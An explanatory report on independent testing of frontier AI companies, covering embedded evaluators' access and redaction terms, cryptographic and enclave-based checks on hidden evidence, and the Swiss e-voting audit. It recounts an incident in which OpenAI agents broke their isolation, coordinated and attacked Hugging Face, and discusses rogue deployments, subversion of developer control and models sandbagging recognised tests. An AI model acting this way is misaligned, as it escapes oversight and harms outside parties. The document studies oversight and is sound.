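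Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. A model could do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by trying to corrupt its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, including whether it monitors the model everywhere staff use it and how it responds to alarms. Apollo's main example is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company during an internal experiment. The argument is sound, though Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

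How much an evaluator can really choose depends on the terms, which have varied a great deal.

### Four sets of terms

The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was a step towards embedding evaluators inside companies. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one, but couldn't make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

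The companies had no right to approve the report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its private information. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't know whether another took part and withdrew. METR offered this option partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. METR disclosed all this and stood by its findings.

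After the July incident, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days to find out what its agents had done and why. OpenAI had been testing the agents on hacking tasks and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

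METR's evaluators had planned to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back once after they asked how it had put together the data, and again after they pointed out that the data were incomplete. The extra visits improved the report. The evaluators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word the agents often used, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

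But OpenAI decided which events the investigators could examine. It set the dates and agreed to seven questions, which excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. METR couldn't query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, because there were about 1,300 of them and they were extremely long. METR called these agents "often-unreliable", and most of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident.

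OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also wrote its own report, partly using METR's findings. METR didn't see that report before publication and didn't check its claims.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff had started. They have company equipment and office space, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports, whereas it had a general veto over METR's sabotage review in March. Its other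 evaluators, such as SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and weaker publication rights.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access in September. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice.
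- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a research lab, has agreed to spend six weeks on site. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.
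- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work. He also argued the programme fell short of Altman's promise because assessors receive only "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, and which ones depends on what each evaluation needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access.

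| Arrangement | Access | Funding | Publication rights | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company pilot, early 2026 | Top internal models with raw reasoning, and private information about their use | METR's standard policy is to take no payment | Companies could redact or anonymise private information but couldn't block the report | Any company, silently, until it approved the use of its information |
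| Investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, and over 70,000 messages and files | No payment, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models | OpenAI could redact anything non-public, and METR could describe the scope and terms | OpenAI, which had to invite the team back for each extra visit |
| METR's team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team | No payment for METR's assessment of research speed, but free use of models | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Anthropic, since the arrangement is voluntary |
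| OpenAI's four assessors, November 2026 | Selected models, data, code and staff, within an agreed scope | METR's policy rules out payment. In 2025 OpenAI said it offered to pay all its outside assessors | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Apollo and Transluce have fixed terms, and OpenAI controls access throughout |

### Apollo's complaint

OpenAI's announcement set out four claims for Apollo to test:

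- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These claims are much easier to refute than a claim that risk is "very low". A single transcript could contradict the claim about internal use, but only someone with access to OpenAI's records could find it.

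Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this.

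If Meinke is right, Apollo can't properly test most of the four claims, because part of one training run provides little evidence about how staff use other models. But OpenAI had promised "selected" models and "relevant" data for the first of two stages, so it could argue that it had never offered more. An agreement that named the models, training runs and records would have left less room for dispute.

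Apollo could at least explain the conditions and limits of its work in public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but it can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A company that narrows the work and still presents the result as a full inspection therefore risks being publicly contradicted.

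### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most substantial published result from an embedded evaluation is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It appeared on November 5, 2026, together with METR's review of the August risk report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, or roughly half a year's work for one person. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

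Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also saw employee surveys and performance data for unreleased models. But METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. Most of the work took place before Anthropic announced its employee-like arrangement, so later assessments may be able to go deeper.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

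The interval covers only part of the uncertainty, because it assumes one way of analysing the scores. Other reasonable choices gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. After also considering other evidence, METR judged that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. All these ranges span two, the number in Anthropic's capability threshold, so the estimate alone can't settle whether Anthropic had crossed it.

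When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make its recent progress look more dramatic than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to standard tests less than its competitors do, which would make the combined figure a poorer guide to Anthropic's own progress. The choice of figure matters because 1.9 is close to a doubling of the company's pace, while 1.4 is well short of that.

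METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI, instead of 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, but it was much less sure about the 80%. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

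Anthropic later said in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. That makes it less likely that METR misread the private data, although both could still be wrong about what the data mean.

### What a reader can still check

Anthropic's redactions covered most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said they were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, since details of how to speed up AI research could make a race between developers worse. But a company would also want to keep those details from its competitors, so Anthropic gives up nothing by acting on this reason.

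METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table listing the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid, but METR said that the table or a note in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. This is much more informative than just saying that a report contains redactions, because readers can see which parts of the argument they have to take on trust.

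They can't tell from the table whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert who saw the same evidence might have reached a different figure.

Readers could still test the analysis of the public scores. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's main graph in several ways, for example by leaving out unreleased models or showing only the largest ones. METR had drawn a trend that became steeper. dprkay found that the points also fitted reasonably well with one large jump when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one. That rate is within METR's interval but would suggest a smaller lasting acceleration. Cotra made another check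 without private data by comparing METR's conclusions with Anthropic's published threshold.

A reader can dispute the trend line, the choice of models and the meaning of the threshold, but can't check the interviews, the surveys or the share of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Much of what embedded evaluators learn is hard for anyone else to reproduce, even when the evaluators are highly skilled.

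Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask about the basis for the redactions. On December 4 Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

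Members of Parliament don't build AI models, so the worry about competitors applies to them mainly because the evidence could leak. Parliamentary committees can take evidence in private, but White didn't offer a confidential reading or propose another expert who could check METR's interpretation. For now, the public has to rely on the judgement of one small team that Anthropic let in.

### Ties, staff and power

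*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. The essay appeared in September, before METR had published the assessment, and objects that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Accountants would normally have to step aside if they had lived with or dated the people whose books they were checking, and Gyges thinks METR might have to do the same under similar rules.

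Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment but accepts free use of the models. These rules cover money but not friendships. OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors also include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which could help with people who move between companies and evaluators. A complete ban on social ties would be hard to apply because few people understand these systems well enough to assess them, and many of those people know one another. A better rule might be to publish each team member's ties and keep anyone with close ties off that assessment.

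METR's record is a partial answer to Gyges. In May, METR judged Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, and in November it said that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold the company hadn't yet conceded crossing. METR (2026) also reported that embedded testers in an exercise at Anthropic found weaknesses in internal monitoring, some of which the company has since fixed. An evaluator that had become an ally would probably have produced fewer such findings. But METR has admitted that its relationships with companies affect smaller decisions, and in its August report it said it had been aware that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. A reader commenting on METR's account of the four-company pilot wrote that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

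The objection that METR has too few staff is weaker now, because METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months and so can hire more people. Still, two and a half full-time staff can examine only a small part of a company the size of Anthropic, and being able to choose what to examine is less valuable when they have time for so little.

More funding wouldn't give embedded evaluators authority over the company. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and Anthropic has likened METR's team to resident bank examiners. American bank examiners work for public regulators. A bank has to show them its records and can't make them leave, and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR has only the access that Anthropic grants, and it can't order Anthropic to do anything. A company can also withdraw voluntary access quickly,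 as Anthropic did when it decided not to let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 before release.

METR has one advantage over a bank examiner in that it publishes its conclusions, whereas regulators generally keep their examination reports on individual banks confidential. Publicity is the main pressure METR can apply, so publication rights matter a great deal in these agreements. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could presumably say so publicly, which might deter Anthropic from ending it lightly but wouldn't restore METR's access.

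Gyges goes further and writes that presenting an embedded METR team as a real check on Anthropic looks suspiciously like an attempt to evade oversight. The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic was trying to do this, and the company could have avoided much criticism by never letting METR in. The more practical danger is that lawmakers take the word "examiner" literally and conclude that they don't need to create a real one.

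### The OpenAI dismissals

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees, who know which records are worth opening and which questions the company would rather avoid. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) covers both sides of the dispute.

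OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

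Both accounts could be partly true. An employee may have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still share something the rules forbid, and a company may enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders can't judge between the two accounts without seeing the messages and the rules. Whoever is right, anyone at OpenAI who is unsure what they may tell an evaluator now has a strong reason to say less.

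The terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo the following month deal with part of this problem. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects the company from rumours and honest misunderstandings, which is reasonable. But asking for confirmation would reveal to OpenAI what an employee had told Apollo, and in a small team OpenAI might easily guess who had spoken.

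It would be safer to give employees written permission to discuss anything within the scope of the assessment, and to let evaluators look for supporting records before telling the company what they had heard. METR made an earlier attempt at this when it asked Anthropic to let its staff read the answers on the assurance checklist so that anyone could object.

### The White House deadline

Outside evaluation may soon become more common, because AI companies have promised it to the US government. On September 29, 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic described the relevant commitment as working with independent external "auditors or evaluators", a phrase broad enough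 to cover an accounting firm or a research group like METR.

On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). OpenAI has presented its four embedded assessments as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, though he thinks the assessments don't meet Altman's promise.

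The deadline could lead companies that have so far allowed little outside scrutiny to hire auditors. But a company could still give its auditor a narrow scope, redact evidence or keep the audit report private. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so auditors may have to start work a month before they know what standards the companies should meet.

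## Cryptographic and hardware checks on hidden evidence

When Anthropic declined to show a parliamentary committee the evidence behind METR's assessment, readers had to rely on METR's description of it. Cryptographic and hardware methods let outsiders check some things about hidden evidence without reading it. A hash commitment shows that a developer hasn't changed a text since publishing its fingerprint. A trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer, runs an agreed test on a secret model and signs the score. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a secret model produced a stated result. All three methods address much narrower questions than METR's evaluators did.

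### Hash commitments

A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. The common SHA-256 function produces a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, so the string can be used to identify the file.

Suppose a developer decides in March to treat a model as dangerous if it scores above 62% on a private biology test. The developer writes "The threshold is 62%", publishes the sentence's fingerprint and keeps the sentence itself secret. In June the model scores 58%, and the developer publishes the sentence. Anyone can now run the sentence through the hash function and compare the result with the fingerprint from March. If the threshold had been 55% and the developer had raised it after seeing the score,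 the fingerprints wouldn't match.

This simple version doesn't keep the secret well. There are only 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, so a competitor who guesses the wording can hash all 101 sentences in well under a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a salt, a long random string, to the end of the sentence before hashing it. With a salt of 256 random bits, the competitor would have to try about 2^256 salts for each percentage, which no computer could do. The developer reveals the salt with the sentence.

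A dishonest developer could still publish separate fingerprints for 55%, 62% and 70%, then reveal only the convenient figure. Readers need to know how many fingerprints exist, and the developer should promise to reveal the figures behind all of them by a fixed date. It should also publish the fingerprints somewhere it can't backdate them, such as a public log that others copy.

Commitments take almost no computation and work for a model of any size, because nobody has to run the model. OpenAI could have published a fingerprint of its private biological thresholds without revealing them. A developer could also hash each paragraph of a risk report with its own salt and print the fingerprints in the redacted version. If a California regulator later obtained the full text that large developers must keep, it could confirm that nobody had rewritten the redacted paragraphs. But a commitment shows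 only that a text is unchanged, so a developer can still commit to a false test result.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

Someone has to run the test honestly, and a trusted execution environment, or enclave, can do this without showing the model to the tester or the questions to the developer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. It also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement of exactly what software the enclave has loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure around this:

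1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement covering both.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall score.
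5. The enclave issues a signed statement that ties the score to fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.

They tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three tests. The enclave ran on an ordinary processor and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU), the usual hardware for AI. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU, mostly because the processor was slower. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

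The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so they compressed it. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the original on the GPU, and compression caused part of the gap. Their procedure lets an enclave certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike. In a safety test, a compressed model might fail at a dangerous task that the original can do.

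Everyone involved has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, which was Amazon in this test. Researchers have broken enclaves in several ways, for example by inferring secrets from side effects of the computation. Running the test on several makers' hardware would make a false score harder to produce, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried a GPU enclave in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial as a test of whether two organisations could agree on a computation. Neither organisation risked real secrets, because the trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions.

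A researcher wrote the evaluation using fake versions of the model and data. Staff at both organisations then reviewed and approved the code before the enclave ran it on those fake versions. The process took 28 minutes even with everyone on the same call, but transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds. Trask and colleagues cite an estimate that GPU enclaves slow computation by less than 5%, so for small tests, getting people to agree may add more delay than the enclave does. The approval step also lets the developer veto any test it dislikes.

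In August 2026, Google announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that outsiders had tested one of its commercial Gemini models with questions Google couldn't see. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the evaluators were AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The evaluators used unreleased prompts and never saw the model's weights.

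This is an advance for anyone worried that developers train their models on the test questions. Google previously asked evaluators to rely on contracts and its promise not to log their prompts. But Google also ran the cloud service that hosted the enclaves, so a sceptic would want someone independent of Google to verify the signatures.

Enclaves could also help with the committee's problem. A second statistician could write an analysis using made-up data, and an enclave could run it on Anthropic's real test scores and release only the estimated speed-up. That would check METR's calculation without exposing the scores, though it couldn't check METR's interviews or its judgement of what the scores mean.

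### Proving what a hidden model answered

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The developer runs the model on its own computers and publishes the answers with a proof that a particular secret model produced them. In systems such as Anthropic's FlashProve, the process works roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It runs the model on the questions and records the intermediate numbers.
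3. It expresses the calculation as a huge set of equations that those numbers must satisfy. It then commits to the numbers in an encoded form that spreads any error widely.
4. A hash of that commitment determines which random checks to make, so the developer can't choose them. If any equation is false, the checks will almost certainly fail.
5. Random masking hides the secret numbers, so a reader learns only that the answers came from the committed model.

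*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied such proofs to whole evaluations. It showed that a model's accuracy or fairness score can be certified in a way others can check while its weights stay private, and demonstrated this on a sample of real-world models. Because the certificates cover public questions, a developer could train on the questions beforehand. A secret test in an enclave makes that much harder.

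Speed was the main obstacle. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues described this approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. Solberg (2026) wrote in *Sable* that zkLLM, a 2024 system, could handle models with up to 13 billion parameters but took up to 15 minutes per inference.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on November 2. It is mainly meant to let users confirm which model answered them, in case a routing service or an attacker has substituted another. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model that uses about 16 billion of its roughly 400 billion parameters for each token. Solberg reports that each proof is about 19 megabytes and hides the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving takes about 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as an ordinary deployment needs to read the same text. The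 trade publication Help Net Security gives a similar range, 70 to 95 times, in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Generating cryptographic proofs is far too slow for every reply from a popular chatbot, but it may be fine for a safety test that a developer runs once. FlashProve processes about 111 tokens per second on one GPU, in passages of 1,024 tokens. By default it proves only the next token after each passage, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. A test of 1,000 such questions, each filling a passage, would take about two and a half hours.

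The abilities that worry people most are among the hardest to cover with a proof, because tests of them are often much longer. At FlashProve's speed, the 100 million tokens that the British institute allowed GPT-5.5 for each simulated network attack would take more than ten days, and the model's context would need to hold far more than 1,024 tokens.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves passages of up to 16,384 tokens from models with about 32 billion parameters. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights, so for now it suits models whose weights are already public.

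FlashProve and Sable also prove claims about a modified version of the model. Companies normally run models with approximate decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary slightly between machines, so both systems substitute a version that uses only whole numbers. The most likely next token differed between FlashProve's version of Maverick and the standard 16-bit version in 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another. A developer would therefore have to show separately that the whole-number version is just as capable at the dangerous task.

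Song tries to avoid this problem by proving that a company's normal software ran correctly, within a tolerance for rounding. To reduce the computation needed, the proof covers only a random sample of the software's computation. If half of that computation is bad, the chance that 105 random samples all miss it is 2^−105. Even a cheat who tried 2^64 times would have less than one chance in a trillion of success.

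However, the guarantee doesn't cover a company that cheats on slightly less than half of the work. Lowering the limit to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much computation. Song's method is also at an earlier stage than FlashProve. Even with 153 samples, one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about seven and a half minutes of GPU time.

| | Hash commitment | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
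|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A text and a random salt | An encrypted model and an encrypted test | A secret model and, so far, mostly public questions |
| What comes out | A fingerprint now and the text later | A signed score | Answers or a score, with a proof |
| Overhead | Almost none | About 48 times the GPU cost on an ordinary processor; under 5% cited for GPU enclaves | About 71 to 93 times for FlashProve |
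| Model handled | Any | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Llama 4 Maverick, with about 400 billion parameters |
| What readers must trust | The hash function and the publication date | The hardware maker and the software in the enclave | The mathematics, the program that checks the proof, and the match between the proved and ordinary versions |

### A genuine score from a weak test

None of these tools can show that a test was good. If the questions are so easy that they can't separate a dangerous model from a safe one, an enclave will still sign the reassuring score. METR's complaint about Anthropic's survey of 16 staff would have been just as strong if Anthropic had committed to every answer in advance.

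These checks also can't show that the developer tried hard to bring out the model's abilities. A model's score can depend heavily on its instructions, its tools and whether it still refuses dangerous requests. A cryptographic proof wouldn't have made GPT-5.5's refusals in SecureBio's biology tests any more informative. A proof would also be valid if the model recognised the test and deliberately gave wrong answers. And a developer could run a test under 20 settings and prove only the lowest score, unless the agreed procedure logs every run.

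A genuine score may also come from a model that nobody uses. Schnabl and colleagues address this by also serving the model to users from an enclave. The enclave loads a model only if its fingerprint matches that of the audited one, and it attaches a signed statement to each reply. FlashProve could do something similar if the developer used the same commitment for the test and the product, and generated a proof of each reply that a user wanted to check.

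Even that would leave out the safeguards around the model. A proof that covered only Claude's weights would have passed throughout the gap in Anthropic's classifiers, because the contractors were using the real Claude. To catch the problem, Anthropic would also have had to commit to the classifiers and prove that they had checked each exchange. The first version of Song's system excludes external classifiers, although Song says a company could cover them with a separate commitment.

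The published accounts of these projects describe no case in which an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof supported a claim in a system card or risk report, or led to its correction. Google's pilot came closest to supporting a developer's safety claim because it used a commercial model and secret questions, but Google presented it as a trial of the method. Anthropic has demonstrated its tools on other organisations' models. NIST is now working with OpenMined on private evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

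## Earlier cases: electronic voting, car emissions and a flu drug

Outsiders have been testing AI safety claims for only a few years, but people in other fields have challenged claims that rest on private evidence for longer. Three well-known cases concern online voting in Switzerland, diesel cars in the United States, and a flu drug that governments stockpiled. In each case, outsiders showed that an important claim was false or poorly supported, but the cases differed greatly in how outsiders got their evidence and how long the correction took.

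### The Swiss hacking test

Four Swiss cantons had been using an online voting system from Swiss Post, the national postal service, for part of their electorate. In 2018 Swiss Post proposed a new version that could serve every voter. Under Swiss rules, which were stricter for this version, voters had to be able to check that the system had recorded their choice, and auditors had to be able to check that nobody had tampered with the count. Swiss Post also had to publish the source code, and anyone had the right to examine it and publish studies of it.

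The federal government and the cantons also required a public hacking test, which ran from February 25 to March 24, 2019. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Vote électronique* (2019), Swiss Post offered between CHF 100 and CHF 50,000 for each useful finding, up to a total of CHF 150,000. Anyone could register, even anonymously, and participants who followed the rules were safe from prosecution. SCRT, a security company working for the government, assessed the reports, so Swiss Post wasn't the only judge of its own system.

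The rules excluded attacks on voters' devices, on the cantons' systems and on the printers who produced the voting papers. Flaws in the source code didn't count as entries either, and people had to report them separately, according to iTnews' *Swiss government invites public to find holes in e-voting system*.

Swiss Post had released the code on February 7, but under a non-disclosure agreement. As Haines, Lewis and colleagues report in *How not to prove your election outcome*, researchers who accepted it couldn't publish a vulnerability until 45 days after their last communication with the code's owners. Each new message restarted the 45-day wait, so the owners could have delayed publication just by continuing to reply. Critics said these terms violated the legal right to publish, and the Chancellery told Swiss Post to review them.

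The test attracted 3,186 registrations, but only 1,090 people or teams logged in and 80 people sent reports. SCRT confirmed 16 of their 173 reports, all about minor departures from good practice, and Swiss Post paid CHF 2,000 in total. Nobody got into the system, changed a vote or broke the secrecy of the ballot. But researchers who studied the code outside the test found three serious flaws.

### A proof that a cheat could fake

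*Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) described the first flaw on March 12. To keep votes secret, the system's servers shuffle the encrypted votes before anyone decrypts them. A dishonest server could replace votes during the shuffle, so each server must produce a zero-knowledge proof that the same votes came out as went in.

The proof relies on commitments, which fix a number without revealing it. In simplified form, a server commits to a number *a* by publishing *H^r* × *G^a*, where *H* and *G* are public and *r* is a random number that hides *a*. The server can't later change *a* unless it knows which power of *H* equals *G*.

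Suppose the server knows that *G* = *H*^5. If it commits to *a* = 1 with *r* = 10, it publishes *H*^10 × *H*^5 = *H*^15. It can later claim that it committed to *a* = 2 with *r* = 5, because *H*^5 × *H*^10 is also *H*^15. In Swiss Post's system, each server made its own *G* and *H* by raising a public number to random powers. A dishonest operator could keep those powers, work out how *G* and *H* were related, and use this to alter votes while still producing a proof that passed every check. Lewis and colleagues published examples of such proofs.

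Scytl, the company that wrote the software, had a formal proof that the system was secure, but the proof assumed that the shuffle was sound. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think the proof contained a mistake, and they found no evidence that anyone had introduced the flaw deliberately. Two other researchers, Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni, found the same flaw independently.

Lewis and colleagues hadn't enrolled in the programme. They downloaded the code from an unofficial copy and confirmed with researchers who had official access that it was genuine. Lewis (2019) says in *How Not To Secure An Election* that they decided not to sign any non-disclosure agreement and contacted Swiss Post as a courtesy. They then agreed a timetable for publication with Swiss Post and the Chancellery. Under the official terms, even someone who reported the flaw on the day the code came out would have had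 to wait until March 24, the last day of the hacking test, to publish it.

Swiss Post replied in *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* that an attacker would need control of its secure computers and help from several insiders. This was a weak defence, because the proof was supposed to expose cheating even if almost all the servers' operators were dishonest. Swiss Post also admitted that the error had been known since 2017 and that Scytl hadn't fully corrected it.

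The government's response was firmer. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019), published the same day as the researchers' paper, said the system didn't meet the legal requirements. Later that month, researchers reported a flaw that also affected the older system, which the four cantons were still using. On March 29 Swiss Post withdrew that system from the May 19 vote, as it announced in *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019). It said it could rule out manipulation of earlier votes because this flaw would have produced invalid votes that showed up in the count.

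Swiss Post later abandoned the older system, and the federal government postponed plans to make online voting a regular option. Both had changed earlier decisions, and the public record links those changes to the researchers' findings far more clearly than it links METR's review to Anthropic's announcement about its threshold. Swiss Post eventually awarded the team CHF 5,000, more than it had paid all the participants in the official test combined.

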